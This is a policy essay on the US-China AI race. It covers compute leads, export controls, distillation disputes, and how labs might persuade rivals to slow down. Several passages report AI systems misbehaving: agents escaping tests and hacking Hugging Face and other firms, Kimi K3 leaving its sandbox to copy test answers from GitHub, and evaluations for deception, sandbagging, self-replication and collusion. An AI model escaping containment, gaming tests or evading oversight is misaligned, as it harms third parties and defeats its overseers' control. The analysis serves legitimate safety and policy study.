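| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
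| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | 0 |
| An eighth | 2 times | 3.25 months | 1.6 months | 0 |

Subtraction would give a negative number for the last entry, but a lab gains nothing from copying a model weaker than its own, so copying alone could at most bring China level with the United States.

Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment work. To slow themselves by 12 months, American labs would have to cut their compute to about a thirteenth, and their lead would shrink to one month even if nobody copied anything. A two-year slowdown would be longer than their entire lead. By this arithmetic, American cuts alone could provide several extra months, but the labs could get the time Amodei wants only if China slowed down as well.

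The formula assumes that each doubling of the compute advantage is worth 3.25 months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines estimates of training compute with test scores and finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 2.9 months or every two months, depending on the averaging method. On those figures, a 16-fold advantage is worth 11.6 or 8 months, and each halving of American compute shortens the lead by less than the formula implies. The 16-fold ratio is also uncertain. Anthropic cites a study that expects an 11-fold advantage if the United States tightens its controls, which would be worth about 11 months under the formula.

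A cut in compute could also shrink the lead by more than the formula suggests. Labs need compute for experiments, so with less of it they would find fewer ways to train models efficiently. This would also slow China somewhat, because it learns from American discoveries. Recursive self-improvement would be a bigger problem for the formula, because a compute advantage might then widen one side's lead every month instead of keeping it constant.

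The evidence on distillation is thin. IFP calibrated its estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, describes a DeepSeek study in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. This shows that copying works within one company and on one kind of problem, but it is weak evidence for an estimate about a whole country. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. But Chan (2026), a fellow at Brookings, told a House committee that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress.

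### Widening the lead and negotiating from it

Anthropic's paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it has left loopholes in those controls and Chinese models are only a few months behind. To reach the larger lead, Anthropic wants the government to stop chip smuggling, keep Chinese labs from using foreign data centres, restrict chipmaking equipment further and declare large-scale distillation illegal. It also wants the government to promote American AI abroad.

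Anthropic's case for keeping a lead is partly about safety. Anthropic shares the fear that close rivals will skimp on precautions, and adds that governments in a tight race will hesitate to regulate. It also considers Chinese safety practice weaker. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic expects talks with China to go best while the United States has a large advantage, partly because the lead would give Washington something to bargain with. It also fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the best AI for repression and military power.

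A lead of that size looks possible in theory. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. If Chinese labs had only Chinese chips and could not copy American labs, a 50-fold advantage would give the United States a lead of about 18 months by the formula, which is the middle of Anthropic's range. This estimate is rough because the 50-fold figure counts new production and leaves out the chips China already has.

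Controls would have to close several routes at once. Chinese firms buy some American chips legally, including, in 2026, more than a million gaming and design cards that fall just below the limits. Smugglers bring in others. Chinese firms also rent chips abroad, because American rules restrict the sale of chips but have not stopped Chinese companies from using them in foreign data centres. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers and carry it home. Enforcement can help, though. After Malaysia began requiring export permits under American pressure, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

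Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued against the controls. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, he said they had failed and complained that Nvidia had lost its Chinese market because of them. He wanted to sell China more chips so that its developers would keep using American technology. Nvidia stood to profit, as 80,000 Hours points out, but other evidence supports his argument. Chan finds that the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term but also pushed Beijing into an all-out effort to make its own chips. Domestic chips took 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 percent or more before 2023. If China stops needing American chips, Washington will lose its power to slow Chinese labs and will have less to offer in a negotiation.

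That market share is weaker evidence of Chinese strength than it seems, because local companies gain share whenever the US government bars Nvidia from selling in China. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Selling chips to China would also leave fewer for American customers, who already want more than they can get. Chan himself would keep the controls but use them selectively.

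Asia Society raises another objection. It says that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls, and that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But its estimate of the current gap is unusually low. In ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim explains how China can produce good models even if the controls are working. A lab can gather enough chips for one impressive training run while the country as a whole still lacks the chips to run many experiments and serve many users.

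A harder question for Anthropic is when the lead would be large enough. Qian asked people in Washington, "How far ahead is far ahead?", and nobody had a clear answer. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against slowing down. Anthropic gives a range, but its paper contains no promise that American labs would slow down once they reached it. The leader would also have to build the lead, perhaps by letting AI systems automate more of their own development, which is one of the things pacing is meant to restrain.

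Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the entire internet. A lead that arrives in 2028 would also come too late to help with that. A wide lead might not make China more willing to stop, either. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader can be willing to pause while the laggard keeps racing. And some people think nobody will be able to control very advanced AI. In their view, as *China won't win the AI race* describes it, whichever country wins the race will kill everyone, including its own people.

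Anthropic's interests deserve the same scrutiny as Huang's. It competes with cheap Chinese models, and the measures it recommends would hold those competitors back.

### Slowing down without waiting for China

In *America First*, mtslive observes that two common beliefs about China are hard to reconcile. One is that China will overtake the United States if American labs slow down, and the other is that China has progressed by copying American models. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American models might slow both countries without a treaty.

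ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. Besides distillation, they can use training methods that American labs have already shown to work, buy specialised data for less a few months later and learn from published research or stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without this "drafting", China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

Some Chinese executives see the same limit. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling any outside models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays a Chinese report that he thought copying Claude could help ByteDance catch up but could hardly put it ahead. DeepSeek's founder warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original.

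If American labs stopped improving their models altogether, Chinese labs would probably catch up in 6.5 to 13 months, depending on how much they could still learn from models already released. They would then have nobody to copy, but they could keep improving their models with their own compute and take the lead. A one-sided halt would therefore last only a limited time, even if Chinese labs benefit as much from following American ones as ChinaTalk believes.

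The ChinaTalk analysis examines two milder options. The first is pacing, through limits on compute or automated AI research. American labs would lose a good part of their lead, but probably not all of it. Under the second, labs would keep building models but test them for longer before release. If drafting saves China six months and American labs wait an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap may barely change or may even widen.

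Release delays would protect the American lead and give the developer time to install safeguards against misuse. They would do much less to prevent loss of control, which could begin before release, during internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Restricting compute or automated research would address that danger more directly, but the United States would give up more of its lead.

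The argument also assumes that Chinese labs will remain followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* illustrates how quickly followers can learn with the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But reproducing an advance quickly doesn't show that a lab could find the next one with less compute. China is closest to the American frontier in agentic coding, where AI systems write and test software on their own, a skill that could also help automate AI research. A Chinese lab that matched American labs in agentic coding might need less help from American models than the average gap suggests.

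Measures against copying would further weaken the effect of an American slowdown on Chinese labs. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences last, the American lead should grow, but Chinese labs will also learn to progress without American help.

Some domestic rules would barely reduce the US lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers proposals that would make large companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can help with mass-casualty attacks. Such rules cost little compared with training a frontier model. David Sacks's warning against excessive US regulation, which he repeated after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, applies less to them than to a cap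 on compute. But they would not slow the growth of capabilities, so anyone who wants to pace AI development would still need stronger measures.

### Seeking an agreement before tightening the controls

A Chinese lab has little reason to trust an American proposal to slow down if it thinks the proposal is meant to keep China behind. Xiao argues in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that for many in Washington, slowing competitors is becoming as important as staying ahead. Anthropic's paper does little to dispel that suspicion, since it recommends slowing China's progress while supporting safety talks with China. A joint slowdown with the controls still in place could also keep Chinese labs in second place.

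The dispute over distillation has deepened suspicion on both sides. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. American labs call it an attack when a rival uses their models without permission to train a competing one. The rival can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the models and how often, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with its models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and concentrated on agentic coding. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described the firms' conduct as a breach of Anthropic's terms of service. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI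 labs* (2026). By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months, over 151 million of them from Alibaba.

Three American security agencies then issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in PJ Media's *China's $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026). The dispute had been a complaint by companies about their customers, but now the US government was accusing the Chinese government of at least looking on.

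Chinese officials had already answered the complaint at a July meeting in Chengdu, where they defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. In September, China rejected the American claims and promised countermeasures if Washington used them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Fudan University (2026) interprets the White House's position as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI aligned with American interests.

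Distillation is not itself illegal, and American companies have trained on Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware relays a report that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for one of its own. But using thousands of fraudulent accounts is hard to defend as standard practice. An American lab whose rival has broken its terms of service on that scale will want more than a promise before it slows down. A Chinese lab may hesitate to share safety information with companies that are pooling intelligence about its conduct and asking their government to punish it.

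On 16 November 2026, the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips from companies such as Nvidia. Two days later, Trump arrived in Shenzhen to meet Xi Jinping. That week, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The US Commerce Department has also tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu postponed releases because it had lost access to chips.

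Yet the new chip restrictions did not stop the two governments from talking. According to the Chinese account, the leaders promised greater cooperation on AI at the same summit. This is weak evidence that controls and diplomacy can coexist, because a general promise is easy to make and neither side had yet agreed to limit anything.

Relaxing the controls does not reliably win trust either. In January 2026, the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's better chips, but Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying it to protect China's own chip industry. US pressure may have changed at least one company's behaviour. The Information reported that Zhang banned outside distillation at ByteDance to avoid angering the White House, although Chinese reporting stresses his doubts about copying. If fear of sanctions played a part, Washington got some restraint from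 a Chinese developer without an agreement.

### Giving the lead a purpose

Amodei's combination of controls and coordination can work only if Chinese leaders believe the controls have a purpose other than permanent American dominance. They now have little reason to believe this, since neither Amodei nor Anthropic has said what the United States would do differently once it was far enough ahead. The American government could state how large a lead it would need before it began to slow its own labs, and which restrictions it would hold steady or ease if Chinese labs slowed down too. That would answer Qian's question and give Chinese leaders a reason to negotiate over the controls instead of only working around them.

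The promise would be risky for the United States. Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI in 2026 ranged from two to nine months, and published scores leave out models that labs have not released, so each side could choose the measure that suited it. The two governments would have to agree on a measure before the promise meant anything, and the US government would still have to convince its own labs that they could safely keep the promise.

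## Making the case for extinction risk to a rival developer

Even a clear promise to slow down once the United States is far enough ahead will not persuade a Chinese lab to slow down if it sees no reason for anyone to do so. In the two-lab worked example, a lab that thought the risk was small went fast whatever its rival did, and the worried lab then had to go fast too.

A sceptical developer will agree to a slowdown only if it believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction, that its own models could be the cause, that slowing down would make the catastrophe less likely, and that the lab proposing the slowdown is sincere.

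### Whether the danger is real

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chinese scientists also signed it, including Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The signatures are little help in judging the views of today's Chinese developers, since Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek two months later.

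The AI researcher Yi Zeng gave an unusually direct warning to the UN Security Council in July 2023, when he said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. He said people had not given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humans", according to the encyclopedia entry *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute included the warning in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), its collection of Chinese statements on AI risk.

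In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. A few months later, a commentator from the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, interviewed Zeng about superintelligence's dangers. China Daily ran excerpts in *Superintelligence development* (2026) under the headline "Better slow than sorry", and noted that the views were not necessarily its own. A Chinese executive who wants to raise these dangers with their board can therefore cite the state press instead of an American competitor.

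Chinese scientists' public statements about AI risk are better evidence of what they can safely say than of what most of them believe. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* warns that experts in China generally avoid voicing opinions that conflict with Party guidelines, and that a prominent person may be repeating a message he was told to promote.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10 percent for extinction, compared with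 5 percent for those who took theirs in North America or Europe. They also gave a higher probability of an extremely good outcome, 15 percent compared with 10 percent for the North American group. But the Asian group covers many countries besides China and includes people who studied in Asia and now work elsewhere.

The wording of the questions may have inflated the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who already feared doom. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 researchers a more open question, which was what one thing worried them most about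 AI. Only 3 percent named existential risks. The two results are compatible, because somebody can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about disinformation this year.

Explaining the risk to a rival developer may help persuade it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the experts who know least about AI safety are also the least concerned about catastrophe. But this may be because worried people are more likely to read about the subject. For example, before anybody had spoken at a Harvard event on existential risk, the audience's median estimate of the risk was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent from researchers asked much the same question.

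The Chinese surveys polled students and the public. In April 2024, two researchers at Peking University questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at their own university, and published the results as *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024). The students ranked AI lowest among several possible causes of human extinction, according to the version published by the Jamestown Foundation. Yet 60.7 percent believed that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. Many of these students will go on to work for Chinese developers, but their answers can't replace a survey of people who already work there.

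Chinese optimism about AI is another obstacle. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of people in China said the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans, according to a New York Times article quoted in *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026). Someone making the case in China will probably have to persuade people who like the technology and have seen it work.

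### Whether the rival's own models could cause it

A developer can accept all this and still think that the danger comes from other developers' models. When Chinese developers write about their own models, they seem to take misuse seriously and to say less about losing control.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest statement. It was written on behalf of Zhipu and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that supplied five of the eight contributors. The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. To choose the zone, the developer estimates how much harm people could do with the model after fine-tuning, a short round of further training that can strip out safeguards. The framework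 makes recommendations to developers in general, so it does not bind Zhipu.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes this risk worse than keeping them private. That is reasonable for a document about open weights, and they adopt red lines for loss of control from a companion framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia. But a developer that followed only their table of decisions would delay publishing a dangerous model while continuing to use it internally.

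DeepSeek conceded in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that users could trick the model into giving dangerous answers, that better reasoning made those answers more practical, and that further training could weaken the model's safeguards. These, too, are dangers of misuse. Alibaba's best-known statement on superintelligence is the roadmap Eddie Wu announced for building it.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone much further into loss of control. For Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it tested 18 models, putting DeepSeek's and Alibaba's beside OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It looked for seven kinds of risk:

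- cyber offence, such as breaking into a server to find a hidden piece of text
- help with biological and chemical weapons, which it measured partly by asking models to find errors in laboratory procedures
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception, including deliberately doing badly on a test
- uncontrolled AI research, in which a model appears to follow its instructions while pursuing another aim
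- self-replication, in which a model installs a working copy of itself on other machines without supervision
- collusion, in which several AI agents work together on a fraud.

The laboratory set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled research. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion. Some of the models trained to reason at length crossed it for self-replication or deception, and the laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Newer models scored worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

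Someone trying to persuade DeepSeek could make good use of this study because a Chinese state-backed institute ran it and treated Chinese and American models alike. Some of its tools are available to any lab, including Inspect, an open-source testing system from the UK's AI Security Institute. But a sceptic could point out that nothing had crossed a red line. The results are also old, since testing ended on 10 July 2025. In February 2026, Shanghai AI Lab published an update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers five of the seven areas in more detail and tests ways to reduce the risks.

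The finding on cyber offence went out of date fastest. On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu wrote in its model card for *GLM-5.3* that this ability "developed faster than we expected". The model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for the previous version. Zhipu had trained the model on hacking exercises, so it expected some improvement, but not this much.

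### Whether accidents have changed anyone's conduct

Accidents are harder to dismiss than test scores. OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test onto the internet hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI later admitted that they had also hit four other services. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three companies, and Meta reported a similar break-in, according to Digital Trends' *AI models keep escaping their sandboxes, and Kimi K3 is the latest*.

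In August, the American firm Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model off the internet. The model went online through a gap in the sandbox and copied the answers to its assigned problems from GitHub, a public site for code. The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* points out that the model did not attack anybody, and Frontier Security admitted that its sandbox had a leak. Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, likewise describes loopholes that the model found in the sandbox. The episode was therefore much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but it showed that a Chinese model, like the American ones, would leave its testing environment if it found a way out.

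OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their models' break-ins. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 and published the weights on 28 August, according to the German site KIberblick (*GLM-5.3*, 2026). A Concordia AI researcher said that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as its reason for delaying an open release (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Moonshot had already published Kimi K3's weights, so it could not withdraw the model, and it did not immediately comment.

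The developers that changed their conduct had all seen the danger in their own systems. Zhipu announced its delay a month after the attack on Hugging Face. The attack may have made Zhipu more cautious, but the company attributed the delay to GLM-5.3's own ability. It added only two weeks of testing before release, which does not amount to pacing.

The delay did not remove the danger either. Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 and found that simple techniques could get past its safeguards, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The model built a complete attack on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing.

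Zhipu has reason to distrust the report because Anthropic is a competitor. But Zhipu can repeat the tests on its own model, and they are cheap enough that it has little excuse not to. A lab will probably persuade a rival more easily by sharing a test the rival can run itself than by publishing its own conclusions.

### Whether slowing down would help

Zhipu also shows how a developer can recognise a danger and conclude that it should share more. When it announced the delay, it wrote that an open world needed "an open shield". It claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. If everyone can run such a model, defenders can find and repair flaws too. Hugging Face similarly used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after safeguards on American models blocked its requests.

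Tse and colleagues build this argument into their framework by weighing the harm people could do with a model against society's ability to withstand it. The same model may therefore be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next. They admit the argument holds only if defences spread faster than attackers gain new abilities. It is strongest for cyberattacks, where defenders can repair a flaw in days. They have much less time to respond to a biological weapon, and extra copies of last year's model might not help at all against a system that could outwit everyone trying to correct it.

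Developers who trail the leader have their own excuse, which is that publishing one more model adds little risk if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Tse and colleagues make this argument, and recommend the strictest checks for models that surpass the closed frontier and lighter ones for models well below it. A Chinese developer six months behind can agree with all of this and still tell the Americans to slow down first. That would be a fair answer to a complaint about one release, but it works less well against an argument about the whole race, because followers add to the pressure on the leader to hurry. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

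The public in China seems to prefer rules to pauses. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) reports Chinese respondents' views on the American open letter that called for a six-month pause that March. Only 27.4 percent supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and 5.65 percent wanted to pause all research on large models. But 90.81 percent thought that every large model used in social services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance. In American polls that year, between 51 and 61 percent supported some kind of pause, though the polls were worded too differently to measure the gap reliably. Still, someone arguing in China would do well to describe the safety work before the delay it requires.

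The case for extra time can start from problems that Zhipu has already acknowledged. Tse and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to make safeguards survive in a published model. Developers can try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, but others have undone the best methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Zhipu has to publish its models with safeguards that anyone can remove, so it would benefit from six more months of work on this problem. "Slow down until safeguards last" is a narrower request than "slow down because AI may kill everyone", and Zhipu could tell when it had been met.

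### Whether the messenger is sincere

Beijing first responded to Amodei's September essay by questioning the motives behind it. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The objection is understandable, since in the same essay Amodei asked for both cooperation with China and continued restrictions on its chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if China could not get the computing power that frontier work requires.

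But Chinese officials did not deny that AI was dangerous. The head of the Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks, and Xi had called in July for measures against those risks, according to GCSP. An essay by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre, explains why American warnings can arouse suspicion anyway. It argues that when Americans speak of "existential risks" from "frontier models", they present their own companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable to controlling it, so China would have to negotiate with the firms that had frightened it.

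Global Times developed the charge in a longer article, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leaders wanted to turn a temporary advantage into lasting barriers for everyone else. Liu Dian of Fudan University said that large companies could absorb the cost of audits and safety tests more easily than small ones. The newspaper also compared the companies' words with their conduct, noting that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra days before it endorsed a slowdown and that Anthropic had committed more than $100 billion to computing from Amazon alone.

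Another suspected motive was the stock market. Amodei published his essay the day after Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion from investors became known, and Zhang suggested that talk of a slowdown could present weaker revenue growth as responsible leadership. This charge fits the timing but not the company's position. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as winning the race, with two profitable quarters. Karpf's own criticism is harder to answer. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

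A Chinese developer may reasonably ask why it should believe a warning that so many American experts and officials reject. David Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending" that their motive was purely altruistic and called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets rules that protect it from competitors. Global Times quoted him approvingly, although Sacks wants America to beat China. Jensen Huang had already claimed in 2025 that Amodei thought AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called that an outrageous lie. Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, disputes the danger itself and thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence.

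Amodei's defenders cite his record. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, calls him "mostly honest" and notes that he wanted safety regulation long before he had the power to influence it. A company can need profits and still care about other things. Anthropic has clashed with the Pentagon over military use, and it promised to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Both Anthropic and OpenAI can say that they lost weeks of work by pausing.

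How much such costs should persuade a rival depends on whether an insincere lab would also have paid them. Suppose a Chinese developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an American lab sincerely intends to be careful. It hears the lab call for a slowdown, which it thinks a sincere lab would do 90 percent of the time and an insincere one 80 percent, because the call is cheap and makes the company look responsible. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the lab is sincere becomes

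(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.33.

Suppose instead that the lab gives up something valuable, which a sincere lab would do 60 percent of the time and an insincere one 10 percent. The same calculation then gives a 72 percent probability that the lab is sincere. In the worked example at D = 100, a lab needed to be at least 50 percent sure that its rival would be careful, so the sacrifice would persuade the Chinese developer to stop racing, but the speech would not. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why another essay would achieve little.

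By this standard, the companies' sacrifices so far are moderate evidence at best. A lab that had just lost control of its agents might pause for a few weeks just to avoid lawsuits, and Anthropic listed at a record value despite its warnings. A stronger signal would be one that a company seeking only dominance would refuse to send. For example, Anthropic could publicly support easing a particular chip restriction if Chinese labs adopted a safety measure that it had adopted too. It could also leave the argument to people with nothing to sell, such as the American and Chinese scientists who already meet with each other.

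### Arguments that travel between labs

Accidents are useful evidence to share with a rival developer because they concern engineering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot have all seen a model leave a test environment, and each could use the others' accounts to check its own sandboxes without accepting a rival's politics or its forecasts about superintelligence. Accident reports are also more credible than warnings, since a company that describes its own failure gives its competitors something to use against it.

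The risk of misuse by third parties could also persuade developers in both countries. Wong (2026) argues in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* that Beijing and Washington both have reason to stop fanatical groups or rogue states from obtaining dangerous AI agents. He proposes that the two governments track such groups together and keep a joint list of warning signs, including hazardous autonomy and power-seeking. Zhipu's framework is already largely about misuse, so an American lab would be raising a familiar subject. It would have to choose its examples carefully, though. In August 2026, researchers found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, a case that Washington and Beijing would probably see very differently.

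The argument that China must not win will not persuade a Chinese developer. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and to agree, the developer would have to see its own success as the threat. Claims about what American labs have seen in unreleased models are little more persuasive, because a rival cannot check them or rule out that they are marketing. A general warning about extinction may persuade someone who already agrees with Zeng, but a company focused on selling practical products can easily put off acting on it.

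The arguments most likely to persuade a rival developer support only some of what an agreement would need. Fear of misuse is a reason to test models longer before release and to improve their safeguards, but loss of control could begin inside a lab that never releases the model. Accidents during tests are more relevant to that danger, because they show models acting against their developers' intentions. Tse and colleagues say they will add loss of control to their list if evidence shows that publishing a model's weights increases that risk. A lab that wanted Zhipu to take the risk more seriously could look for such evidence in Zhipu's published models. For instance, it could test whether altered copies become harder to stop or correct, and give Zhipu what it needs to repeat the experiment.

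## Starting with rivals under one government

A Chinese developer that hears an American proposal to slow down can reasonably ask whether American developers have managed to slow down among themselves. That should be easier, because they answer to the same government and courts, no export controls divide them, and researchers move between them often enough that people at one lab usually know people at the others.

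Since 2018 the American labs have made many promises to one another and to the public, and some have given up weeks of work, but they have done very little by agreement. When two labs agree to pause, each has an obligation to the other and can object if the other resumes. Without an agreement, labs that happen to pause in the same month can start again without breaking their word, and each learns little about what the other will do next time.

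### Early promises and shared tests

In its *Charter* (2018), OpenAI made the most generous promise, which was to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of development would become a race without time for precautions.

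OpenAI has not announced that any rival met those conditions, and it alone decides whether one has. The promise also depends on one lab being clearly ahead. When two labs are nearly level, each can believe that the other should give way. OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023. Reuters reported in *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) that the board, which had just dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, approached Amodei about a merger. Amodei declined, and Altman soon returned. By November 2026 OpenAI was describing a different strategy. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers must keep competing while they work out common standards.

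The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, requires much less of its members. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, threats and worrying new capabilities. xAI was not a member at the time. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often members have warned each other or whether anyone acted on a warning.

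In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house tests on each other's models. Each gave the other access through its API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model, and relaxed some outer safeguards so that testers could see how the model itself behaved. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to preserve themselves or undermine oversight. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for scheming, invented facts, and resistance to users who tried to override the models' instructions or safeguards.

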